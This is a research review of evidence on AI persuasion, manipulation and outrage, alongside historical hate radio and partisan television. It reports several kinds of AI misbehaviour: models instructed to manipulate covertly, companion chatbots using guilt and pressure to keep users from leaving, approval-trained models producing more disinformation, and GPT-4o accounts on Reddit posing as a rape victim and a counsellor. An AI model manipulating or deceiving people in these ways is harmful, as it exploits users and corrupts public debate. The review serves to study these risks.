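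The strategies differed by at most 7.5 pp, and part of that was chance. The paper's significance test implies that the variance between strategies was about three times what chance alone would produce, which puts the standard deviation of their true effects at roughly 1.8 pp. Under the bell-curve calculation used for campaign ads, the best of ten such strategies would be about 2.8 pp better than average, and the best of a thousand about 5.8 pp. A more skilful emotional appeal of the same kind would therefore probably add a few points to the 20 or so that an ordinary strategy gains. A new kind of appeal could do better, because the calculation covers only strategies like these eight.

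Much of the effect may come from something all eight strategies shared, such as spending seven minutes on the cause. The control group talked about a different subject, and no group read a neutral description of the petition, so the experiments can't show how much of the increase required persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty in using AI this way would be getting people to talk to it.

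### Moving people who already agree

In an exploratory analysis, the AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among those who did. This pattern fits the distinction political scientists make between persuasion, which changes minds, and mobilisation, which gets supporters to act.

Suppose 300 people in a group of 1,000 already support a petition, and 30 of them would sign it without encouragement. If AI raises the signing rate among supporters by 30 percentage points and has no effect on anyone else, the number of signatures rises from 30 to 120. The group's average opinion doesn't change, so a study that measured only opinions would find no effect.

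Angry political messages seem to spread mainly among people who already agree with them. These readers can't become much more convinced, but they may be the easiest to move to action. A system good at provoking outrage could therefore increase protests, donations or harassment without changing anyone's mind. The petition results support only part of this argument, because signing is easy and legal, and emotional activation had no clear advantage over calmer strategies.

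The number of existing supporters also limits what mobilisation can achieve. Once most of them have acted, a campaign has to persuade other people or ask its supporters to do something harder.

Action and division may also increase together. *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention* (2026) cites research on government petition sites in Korea and the United Kingdom, which found that language condemning other people fostered polarisation. Outrage on such a site could therefore deepen hostility even if it attracted no more signatures than a calm appeal.

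### Instructions to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether AI becomes more persuasive when it uses manipulative tactics. In nine experiments, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that was told to pursue a hidden goal using manipulative tactics. Others talked to a version that had the same goal but was told not to deceive them.

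In the policy conversations, the manipulative version used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other version. Yet the two had similar effects on people's opinions and on their willingness to sign a petition or donate. Results on other topics were mixed. The manipulative version was better at strengthening existing views about investments, and it changed more people's minds about supplements.

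Appeals to fear and guilt were among the tactics the model used most, but people were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations that contained them. People were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model used "othering and maligning", which means portraying a group as alien or bad. Of the eight tactics, this is the closest to provoking outrage.

However, the researchers did not randomly assign individual tactics or adjust these results for the number of comparisons. The model may have used guilt when participants were already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective. It may also have maligned a group more often when participants had already said they disliked that group. Testing whether maligning persuades people would require assigning it at random.

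### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer an AI friend or partner, and their owners have a commercial reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what happens when a user says goodbye. In records from three chatbots, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations included a goodbye, so an app often gets a clear signal that the user is about to leave.

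In one audit, GPT-4o played the user on six companion apps. It held 200 conversations on each app, exchanging four messages with the companion and then saying goodbye. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies to the goodbye used guilt, pressure or some other emotional tactic to delay the user's departure, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never did this. The audit can't show whether the companies designed these replies or the models had learned them from other text.

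To measure the effect of such replies, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies, chosen at random, and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how much they would want to stop using the app.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
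|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Objects that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues report an increase in engagement of up to 14-fold. The ratio is large because people sent almost no messages after a neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, the most effective reply kept people about 80 seconds longer and drew three or four more messages.

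The hint, which the researchers classed as an appeal to the fear of missing out, worked by making users curious. It did not significantly raise their wish to quit, whereas pretending to grab the user's arm, pleading and complaining all did. A company could therefore use the hint with little risk of driving customers away.

Statistical analysis linked anger to more messages and more words, but not to more time in the chat. Some people stayed just long enough to object. One asked, "Are you threatening me?" after the chatbot pretended to grab their arm. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. Among people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75% said again that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, apparently out of ordinary manners.

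A feed that gives weight to replies would count an angry objection as a success. But the hint produced more messages than any of the replies that made people angry, so a system trained to maximise messages in this experiment would have learned to arouse curiosity.

The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it did not depend on a long relationship. But each participant received it only once, and users would probably stop believing an app that claimed every evening to have one more thing to say. A more capable model might keep finding new and interesting reasons to stay, but these experiments used fixed replies, so they did not test that.

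### Training on an audience's approval

A developer can reward a model whenever an audience prefers its messages, and the model will learn whatever wins approval, even if the developer never chose an emotional tactic. Qian, Lei and colleagues (2025) built such a system for social media posts in *Designed to Spread*. One program predicts how likely particular users are to share or reply to a post. Another sets how much to strengthen or weaken six features, including emotion, storytelling and practical value, and GPT-4 rewrites the post accordingly. Training rewards rewrites that are predicted to spread further and that keep the original meaning.

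In tests on social media data and in a user study, Qian and colleagues found that the system significantly improved posts' potential to spread. The posts were about the Olympics and films, and the emotion setting targeted feelings such as excitement and delight. Someone could presumably use the same method to provoke anger, but these tests don't indicate how well it would work.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training models on audience approval makes their messages more false or inflammatory. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different life stories and chose between pairs of messages. The researchers then trained each model to imitate the winning messages. In a second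 version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

The table shows results for that second version. The win rate is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50% means no improvement. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each message was false, misleading or populist.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Problem measured | Share of messages before → after |
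|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Populism | 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Populism | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% |
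| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Most of the problems increased even though the models were told to stay truthful. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, comes from Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 false posts to about 49 in a test of 1,024 news stories. Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter on the same task while its posts became more popular with the simulated audience, so winning approval did not always require more falsehood.

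The paper's summary also pairs some gains with harms from different training runs. For elections, it puts Llama's 4.9 pp gain beside increases in disinformation and populism from a Qwen run that gained only 2.4 pp. The table above compares gains and harms from the same run.

Populism is the measure closest to outrage, and training raised the share of populist statements by 2 to 3 percentage points. In one example, the original model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution, while the trained model wrote of "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The share also rose when El and Zou had GPT-4o-mini simulate a different audience, described by traits such as age and income instead of life stories. Election disinformation did not rise on average with that second audience, so the finding on populism is more robust than the one on disinformation.

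However, every training run used a simulated audience, and a language model may choose inflammatory writing more often than people do, or may just choose writing similar in style to its own. El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the 55.9% in simulation. They ran no such check for campaign statements or social media posts. The tests of 617 real campaign ads found no consistent advantage for anger, which is a reason to doubt that voters would favor the campaign statements as GPT-4o-mini did.

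Real users could also penalise falsehoods that a simulated audience misses, because they may know something about the subject or see a correction. El and Zou raise this possibility. But a company that trained on millions of real clicks would have far more data than this experiment, and could repeat the training as its audience changed. El and Zou trained each model once on 1,024 examples, and both models had 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether a larger model or longer training would produce more inflammatory messages.

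Companies that sell access to their models can block some of this training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election content through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the job. They report no comparable restriction on training a model for sales or social media engagement.

### Does a more capable model provoke more outrage?

No published experiment appears to have measured how much more outrage or hostility AI-written messages provoke as the AI becomes more capable. The closest evidence is on manipulation, from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which compares Gemini 3 Pro with its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model used manipulative tactics more often, whether or not it was instructed to, but it was not significantly better at changing people's beliefs or behaviour.

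The study is weak evidence that models have stopped getting better at manipulation as they become more capable. Its 610 participants were too few to detect a modest difference between two models, and it measured whether people changed their minds or acted, not whether they became angry. A newer model might be much better at provoking anger even if it is no better at persuading people about policy.

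Comparing models from different companies would be another problem, because companies train them to refuse different requests. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme positions, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any request. A model that refused to write hateful posts would score as harmless in a test of outrage, even if it were very good at writing them.

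*From Detection to Characterization* notes that large-scale analysis of ragebait written by ordinary users is still limited, so researchers know little even about the human baseline. Without that baseline, nobody can say whether an AI's most provocative post is worse than what people already write and feeds already promote.

A direct test could build on the experiments that moved hostile posts up and down people's feeds on X. Several generations of open models, which researchers can train not to refuse, would each write posts meant to anger a particular group. Researchers would add these posts to some volunteers' feeds and show other volunteers the most provocative human posts on the same subjects. They would measure how angry people felt while scrolling, how much they shared, and how warmly they felt towards opponents. They would continue for several weeks to find out whether people got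 used to the posts.

Ethics would limit such a test. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause participants real harm in an experiment. Volunteers have already agreed to see more hostile posts for a week, so a short and mild version seems feasible. It could show whether newer models provoke more anger than older ones, but researchers could not let a model try everything it could.

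## Hate radio and partisan television

Nobody could ethically run an experiment that incites people to serious violence, but governments and broadcasters have incited it, and economists have estimated the effects of some of these broadcasts. Their estimates are the main historical challenge to the finding that campaign messages change very little. They cover votes, denunciations and killings as well as opinions.

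### How a hill can serve as an experiment

To measure a station's effect, researchers look for a natural experiment, in which chance decided who could receive the broadcasts. Comparing listeners with non-listeners would not isolate the effect, because people who already hate a minority are more likely to tune in to a station that attacks it. FM radio signals travel roughly in straight lines, so a hill can block them. Of two similar villages a few kilometres apart, one may have reception and the other none. If more people in the village with reception joined in violence, the broadcasts are a likely cause.

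The comparison would be misleading if villages with good reception also differed in other ways, for example by being higher up or nearer a city. Researchers therefore adjust for altitude and distance from the transmitter. They also check that reception is unrelated to things the broadcasts could not have changed, such as how far a village is from a main road.

### RTLM and the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists who had seized control of Rwanda's government led a genocide that killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which members of the extremist movement had founded the year before, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to kill them.

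Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used terrain maps to predict RTLM's reception in 1,065 villages, then compared reception with the number of people local courts later prosecuted for the violence. Villages with full reception had 62 to 69% more prosecutions than villages with none. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide, or 9.9% of the total, to the station. The station's share was 29% for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 6.5% for violence by other civilians.

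RTLM reception within a village accounted for about 6,000 of the extra militia members, and spillovers from villages with reception within 10 kilometres accounted for about 16,000. The spillover estimate is imprecise, and the true number could plausibly be as low as a quarter of that.

The state station, Radio Rwanda, broadcast much less extreme material, and villages that could receive it had no more violence than villages that could not. This suggests that RTLM's content mattered, not just access to radio. Prosecutions are an imperfect measure of violence, so Yanagizawa-Drott also used a household survey from 1999 and 2000. Mothers in areas with RTLM reception had lost more children, mainly sons, which fits the killers' tendency to target males.

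### Disputes over the estimate

The political scientist Scott Straus had earlier argued against the popular view that radio drove the genocide. His *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* describes a survey of 210 convicted perpetrators in Rwandan prisons. About 85% of those who answered said radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as their main reason. Most said that an official, a local leader or a group of violent men had recruited them face to face. Straus also found that the most inflammatory known broadcasts came after mid-May, when most of the killing was over. But only four of the 34 transcripts he studied are known to date from the first and worst month, so the evidence on timing is weak.

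The survey and the later estimate conflict less than they first appear to. In the survey, 15% said radio led them to take part, which is not far from the later estimate of 9.9%. A man recruited at his door by a militia would probably say that radio had nothing to do with it, even if the militia's leader had acted on a broadcast. Straus himself concluded that RTLM had a "marginal but real impact", partly by encouraging the most violent men and strengthening local extremists.

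*Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, an article by the American free-speech group FIRE, makes a different objection, that reception is a poor measure of listening. Rwandans often gathered where the signal was good, and one militia member listened on his shop roof and told people below what he heard. It also reports that a statistical model predicted each area's violence about equally well with and without data on reception.

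Neither objection refutes the estimate, though they make the exact figure less certain. Random errors in measuring who listened would usually make an effect look too small. A station could also cause a tenth of the violence but add little to the predictions if other factors explain most of the differences between villages.

Comparing villages also cannot measure the station's effects on the whole country. Straus thinks RTLM helped extremists defeat moderates within the government's own side, which would have affected villages with no reception too. According to the political science site Good Authority, an estimate like Yanagizawa-Drott's cannot disprove Straus's argument that the messages mattered only in a wider context of violence. Nationwide effects could make the 9.9% too low, but it could also be too high, because RTLM's founders might have found another way to spread their message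 if the station had never existed.

### German radio before and after Hitler took power

Much of Germany is fairly flat, so *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses distance from transmitters and two sudden changes in what German radio broadcast, in addition to hills.

| Period | Political content | Estimated effect on the national Nazi vote |
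|---|---|---|
| Before 1929 | Almost none | No clear effect in 1928 |
| 1929 to January 1933 | For the government, with the Nazis almost entirely excluded | 4.1 pp lower in September 1930 |
| From 30 January 1933 | For the Nazis | 2.9 pp higher in March 1933 |

The reversal is the best evidence that radio caused these effects. Places with good reception may have differed from the rest, but those differences would not normally change direction just as Hitler became chancellor. The Nazis also used arrests and violence in the 1933 campaign, which could distort the second estimate if these were more common in places with good reception.

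Hitler first spoke on the radio after becoming chancellor, and he spoke 16 times in the five weeks before the March election. Yet the earlier broadcasts against extremism seem to have worked better. Adena and colleagues estimate that they changed the votes of 36.8% of the listeners who could have been persuaded, compared with 9.8% for the Nazi broadcasts. Both estimates assume that four voters listened per radio subscription. The Nazi campaign was short and aimed at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio, and it is easier to turn people against a party than to win their votes for one. Still, the comparison suggests that the Nazis gained more from controlling the stations than from any special skill at propaganda.

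### Where Nazi propaganda backfired

Adena and colleagues also studied radio's effects after Hitler became dictator. They counted antisemitic letters that ordinary Germans sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and deportations of Jews up to 1942, many of which followed denunciations by neighbours. An increase of one standard deviation in signal strength raised the number of letters by 22% and deportations by 21%. A stronger signal had no clear effect on the attacks on synagogues in November 1938, which the Nazi party organised.

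These averages combine opposite effects in different places. The researchers used attacks on Jewish communities during the Black Death, almost 600 years earlier, as a sign of deep-rooted antisemitism. In towns where such attacks had happened, radio's effect was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average. In towns that had a Jewish community at the time but no attack, a stronger radio signal was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters. Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who knew the propaganda was false came to distrust the regime, and that some may have hidden Jews.

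Medieval violence is an indirect measure of opinion in the 1930s, and towns with a history of it may have differed in other ways. But Adena and colleagues found a similar pattern with a more recent measure, the 1924 vote for extreme nationalists. Radio had larger effects where more people had voted for them.

### Fox News and the Republican vote

American cable viewers can change the channel whenever they like, so partisan television is a test of influence without a state behind it. People watch a channel more when it comes early in their cable company's list, and *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used this to study Fox News, a conservative channel. Fox was 25th on some lists and 65th on others, largely because of when each company had added it. Its position did not predict how an area had voted before Fox existed, or how much local satellite customers, who all had the same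 national list, watched Fox.

Where Fox was one standard deviation higher on the channel list, people watched it for about 2.5 minutes more a week. Among those who watched more because of its position, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.3 percentage points. The same test for MSNBC, a rival channel that became openly liberal, gave an estimate near zero, but with a wide margin of error.

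Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which watching Fox makes people more conservative, which makes them want to watch more Fox. In the model, removing Fox from cable would have lowered the Republican vote by 0.46 percentage points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grew because Fox gained viewers and became more conservative. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Yurukoglu said the later effects were larger than the researchers had expected. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about viewers' habits, so they are less certain than the 0.3-point result. But even half the 2008 figure would be several times the effect of an average presidential ad in a survey.

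Fox was also more conservative than would have maximised its audience. According to the model, a channel that aimed only for viewing time would have been much closer to the centre, and would presumably have changed fewer votes.

### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who had tested deep canvassing in Miami, ran a true experiment on partisan television in 2020. They recruited Fox viewers. According to the journalism magazine CJR (2022), these viewers watched about 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% were Republican. Of 763 viewers, Broockman and Kalla paid 304 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, and quizzed them to check that they were watching. The paid viewers averaged 5.8 hours of CNN a week in September, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*.

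The summary *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* describes how the viewers learned new information and became more moderate in their attitudes. The researchers attribute this partly to what they call partisan coverage filtering. Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, explains this as networks choosing which facts to report based on whether those facts help their own side. A viewer can therefore get a distorted picture even if every report is true.

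Broockman told the conservative student outlet The College Fix that participants went back to Fox, and to their earlier beliefs, once the payments stopped. The experiment cannot show whether CNN's effect faded by itself or Fox persuaded them back. Either way, even strong partisans' opinions depend partly on what they keep watching. A channel with a loyal audience can renew its influence every night, unlike a campaign ad or a single conversation with a chatbot.

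### Broadcasts that help people act together

Incitement can also cause violence without changing anyone's opinion of the victims. Suppose each of 100 men would join an attack only if he expected at least 30 others to join. Nobody attacks if each expects to be alone, but all 100 join if a broadcast convinces them that 40 men will take part. In an earlier version of the Rwandan study, Yanagizawa-Drott (2012) modeled radio as increasing violence partly by helping people coordinate in this way.

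The Rwandan data partly support this. Where few people in a village could hear RTLM, militia violence hardly increased with reception, but it rose sharply once a large enough share could hear the station, although the margins of error are wide. RTLM also told listeners that the government would not punish killers and would treat Hutus who refused to help as accomplices of the enemy. The threat was believable because militias and soldiers were already killing Hutus who opposed the genocide.

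Coordination cannot explain all of radio's effects. Learning that an attack is safe and popular might not sway someone, but it should not make them less willing to join. The backfiring in Germany therefore suggests that radio also changed what people believed.

### Which conditions could greater skill supply?

Besides their messages, RTLM and Nazi radio had the advantages of repeated broadcasts, weak competition, existing hatred and state backing. Fox had no state backing, but it had years of repetition and an audience that mostly agreed with it. A more skilful persuader could create some of these advantages more easily than others.

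Repetition is the easiest feature of these broadcasts for an AI to reproduce. It requires an audience that wants to come back, and a useful or entertaining AI could give people a reason to do so every day. The AI could also repeat one argument in a thousand different forms at almost no cost.

A broadcaster usually needs power over other news sources to keep competition weak. The Nazis kept other parties off the air. In Rwanda, newspapers offered other views, but many people in the countryside could not read, and RTLM's effect was weaker where more people had been to school. Fox had competitors, but PolitiFact quotes Broockman as saying that viewers of partisan media "don't want to watch alternatives". A company whose assistant became most people's main source of news could have a similar advantage, even if the assistant were no better at arguing than its rivals. Martin and Yurukoglu found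 that cable news would have much more influence over elections if one owner controlled all the channels.

Even a skilled propagandist cannot quickly create hatred that built up over centuries, but skill could help them find people who already hold it. Nazi radio reached both receptive and hostile towns, and lost support in the hostile ones. An AI that could tell them apart would avoid that loss by contacting only the receptive ones. Choosing the audience may therefore matter more for hate propaganda than for ordinary policy arguments, which affect most people in roughly the same way.

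Official backing is the hardest for AI to replace. It could imitate a minister's voice, but it could not stop the police from arresting people who acted on the recording. Private conversations are also a poor way to coordinate a crowd, because people can't tell what others have heard.

Those who fear AI more could reply that people only need to believe there is a crowd, and that AI can cheaply simulate one with fake accounts. The deception would not have to last, because the crowd would become real once enough people joined. That seems most plausible for online harassment, where taking part is easy and carries little risk. Someone deciding whether to join a physical attack has more reason to check who else has turned up, and in Rwanda recruiters went to people's homes.

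## AI persuasion outside the laboratory: elections, covert campaigns and Reddit

The US midterm elections of November 2026, held five months after the first report that AI had beaten champion debaters, were an early chance to see whether AI's persuasiveness in the laboratory carries over to real voters. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) examined the elections and covert social media campaigns and concluded that it does not.

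### AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms

Researchers at Wesleyan University keep the best count of AI in campaign advertising. They follow news reports, search for ads with an AI disclaimer, and look for AI visuals and deepfakes, which show people doing or saying things they never did. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports 164 ads by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them. By mid-October the count was 220 ads and $137 million, and the latest spending total is at least $187 million.

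*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 total. The ratio is so large because the 2024 total was only roughly $60,000. Both totals are probably too low, because researchers have to spot many AI campaign videos by eye. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of these videos carried no disclosure.

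Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for about 90% of the total, which Deck gives as a share of ads and Tadepalli as a share of spending. The October figures fit spending better, since Republican groups then accounted for about 80% of the messages (Amos, *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*, 2026) and 88% of the money (EconoTimes, *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

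AI-generated political ads do not seem to have helped much. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists, after heavy losses, said campaigns were still learning how to use AI. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. In California, Spencer Pratt appeared as Batman and Steve Hilton as a gladiator, and both lost.

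Distrust of AI may have cost some sponsors support. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Axios that the left and the right both distrust AI and want authenticity (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026). In the same article, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor warns that a fake can affect viewers emotionally even when they know it is fake. A deepfake could therefore make people angrier at a candidate without changing how they vote, and that anger would not show up in the election result.

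Ads are also a poor test of what AI did well in experiments. It beat expert persuaders by putting dozens of facts into a long text conversation, which a short video cannot do. The $187 million paid to show ordinary ads in which AI had made some or all of the pictures and sound.

### Chatbots that text voters

A few campaigns used AI to hold conversations with voters. Ace Parsi, a Democratic congressional candidate in West Virginia, had chatbots text voters, though he described himself to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) as "personally pretty against AI". In a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, a group called Defend Our Courts used a chatbot to text voters the group had identified as undecided. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received messages and over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9%.

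Tadepalli cites a campaign that did slightly better. It got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

If each person who replies moves by 13 pp, as in the experiments against expert persuaders, the average shift among everyone the campaign texted is 0.017 × 13 ≈ 0.22 pp. The table shows how this average changes with the assumptions.

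| Assumption | Calculation | Average shift among everyone texted |
|---|---|---|
| Full laboratory effect | 1.7% × 13 pp | 0.22 pp |
| Only 15% of the effect lasts, as after several months in the experiments | 1.7% × 13 pp × 15% | 0.03 pp |
| Wisconsin's response rate | 0.9% × 13 pp | 0.12 pp |
| Candidates are harder to sell than policies (4 pp) | 1.7% × 4 pp | 0.07 pp |
| Only the 15% of repliers who stay engaged are moved | 1.7% × 15% × 13 pp | 0.03 pp |
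| One person in ten replies | 10% × 13 pp | 1.3 pp |

The 4 pp in the fourth row is roughly the largest shift between presidential candidates that Lin and colleagues found in the United States. It is probably a better guide to an election than 13 pp, which came from policy questions. Several of the reductions could also apply at once. If the initial effect were 4 pp and only 15% of it lasted, the table's estimate would fall to 0.01 pp.

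Other factors could raise the estimate. The effect of a conversation two days before the vote has little time to fade. People who never reply may still read the first message, and those who do reply may repeat an argument to friends. It is unknown whether people who reply are easier or harder to persuade than paid participants. Some will be undecided voters with a real question, some will be committed supporters, and some will be opponents who want to annoy the campaign.

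For comparison, ordinary campaign texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in research described by Northeastern University. The two figures are not directly comparable because one measures turnout and the other opinion. But a plain reminder needs no reply, so it can affect many more of the people who receive it.

### Why reach may matter more than skill

In this calculation, doubling the reply rate raises the result as much as doubling the persuasive effect, but the reply rate has more room to grow. It could in theory rise almost sixtyfold. If people start at an average of 50 on a 100-point scale, conversations can move them by at most 50 points on average, about four times the present effect.

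Simon reports an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. This saving of a quarter to a half is far smaller than the fall in the cost of writing the messages, because a campaign still has to pay to reach people who mostly ignore it.

More capable AI might raise the reply rate itself by writing better opening messages. In Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, one vendor says that some people reply more readily when they know they are texting an AI, though this is an anecdote from someone selling the product. The same article describes voters who feel overwhelmed by campaign texts and have begun to ignore them. If every campaign sends better opening messages, they will all still compete for the same limited attention, and the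 gain could wear off, as it seems to have done with Upworthy's headline style.

### Voters who start the conversation

Unlike a campaign, a chatbot that people already use does not have to interrupt them. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a Pew survey from June 2026 in which about half of American adults used chatbots, a quarter used them daily, and about four in ten used them to search for information.

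Some of these searches are about how to vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, how to help stop Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude linked to voter guides and advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than a city councillor who was also running.

If one in ten of the adults who search with chatbots asked for this kind of advice, they would make up 4% of all adults, more than twice the share who replied to the campaign's texts. They would also want an answer, often just before voting. If every answer favoured the same candidate and moved the people who asked by 4 percentage points, the shift across all adults would be 0.16 points. Opposing campaigns would not see the conversations, so they could not reply to them.

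In this case, Claude was helping a voter towards a goal she had stated rather than promoting a candidate of its own. The risk depends on whether popular chatbots lean the same way when the user has no goal. A company could cause such a lean unintentionally, and with a large enough audience, even a model no more persuasive than today's could affect a close race.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

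Researchers at the University of Zurich also tested AI persuasion on people who wanted to hear arguments. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and publicly credit the comments that change their minds. The researchers secretly used GPT-4o to reply from anonymous accounts. Linch reports that the rate at which these accounts changed minds was at the 98th percentile of the forum's users.

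OpenAI had earlier tested the same model on arguments like those in the forum and placed it at about the 78th percentile. On a bell curve, the gap between this and the Zurich result is about 1.3 standard deviations. Linch takes this as a sign that ordinary tests may underestimate what models can do. But part of the gap may come from a difference in what was measured. OpenAI paid contractors to rate the quality of written arguments, whereas the Zurich accounts were judged by whether users said they had changed their minds.

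A high percentile also shows only how an account ranks against other commenters. If most of them hardly ever change anyone's mind, an account can beat 98% of them and still fail in most discussions. The researchers compared AI accounts with whoever else was commenting, presumably including many people who were there to chat or show off, so the comparison was not randomized as the contests with debaters were. The forum is also unusual in having so many people who have asked to be proved wrong.

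The accounts lied about who they were. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and another as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Readers cannot check such claims and may feel unable to challenge them, so these invented experiences may explain much of the accounts' success. The experiment does not separate their effect from that of the arguments.

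Users had not agreed to take part and did not know they were arguing with a machine. Facebook's 2012 experiment raised similar consent problems, but Facebook only hid genuine posts, while the Zurich accounts posted false stories about rape and racism. An abuse victim who confided in the "counsellor" would have been talking to software. The researchers scrapped the study after a backlash.

Linch thinks the dishonesty, though unethical, makes the result more relevant, because people who use AI for serious harm will also lie. This is a fair point about realism, since experiments that forbid deception may miss some of what a malicious persuader could achieve. Researchers can't ethically deceive the public to find out how much.

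### Covert influence campaigns

Since 2024 OpenAI has published reports on covert influence operations that used ChatGPT, many of them run from Russia, China and Iran. Investigators often grade such operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far the material spreads beyond the accounts that planted it. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above 2. Tadepalli notes that many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

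Tadepalli concludes that AI persuasion has been ineffective even for highly motivated operators willing to deceive people. But the scores he cites come from a 2024 report, so they are weak evidence about what such operators could achieve with newer models.

OpenAI can report only the operations that use its models and that it catches. A careful operator could run an open model on private computers and never appear in a report, so the published cases may be clumsier than average. But an operation that swayed millions of people would be hard to hide from journalists and platforms, even if nobody could tell which model had written the posts.

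### Swarms of AI accounts

Older networks of fake accounts were easy to recognise because they repeatedly posted the same text. In an AI swarm, software would run thousands of accounts, each with its own history and style. The accounts could reply to each other, join ordinary conversations, and change tactics when a message failed.

A swarm's main advantage would be making an opinion look common. This could sway people even if no single message was persuasive, because people often judge what is reasonable by what others seem to think. A swarm could also help its posts reach real users by replying to them, since a feed's ranking algorithm might count the replies as genuine interest and show the posts more widely. The early operations that answered their own posts were trying a crude form of this.

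The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts that posted against limits on chip exports and argued that Nvidia should be free to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that anonymous accounts with stock phrases changed anyone's mind, and he may well be right about individual readers. But his test is whether anybody remembers a post that converted them, which would miss the effect a swarm is designed to have. Someone who saw forty similar posts might come to think the view was widespread without remembering any of them.

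A platform could measure that by identifying a network, recording which real users saw its posts, and comparing their beliefs about public opinion with those of similar users who didn't see them. Only the platforms have the viewing records. Outsiders can count fake accounts and posts to gauge how much effort went into a campaign, but they can't tell what effect it had.

### Is AI persuasion missing, or only early?

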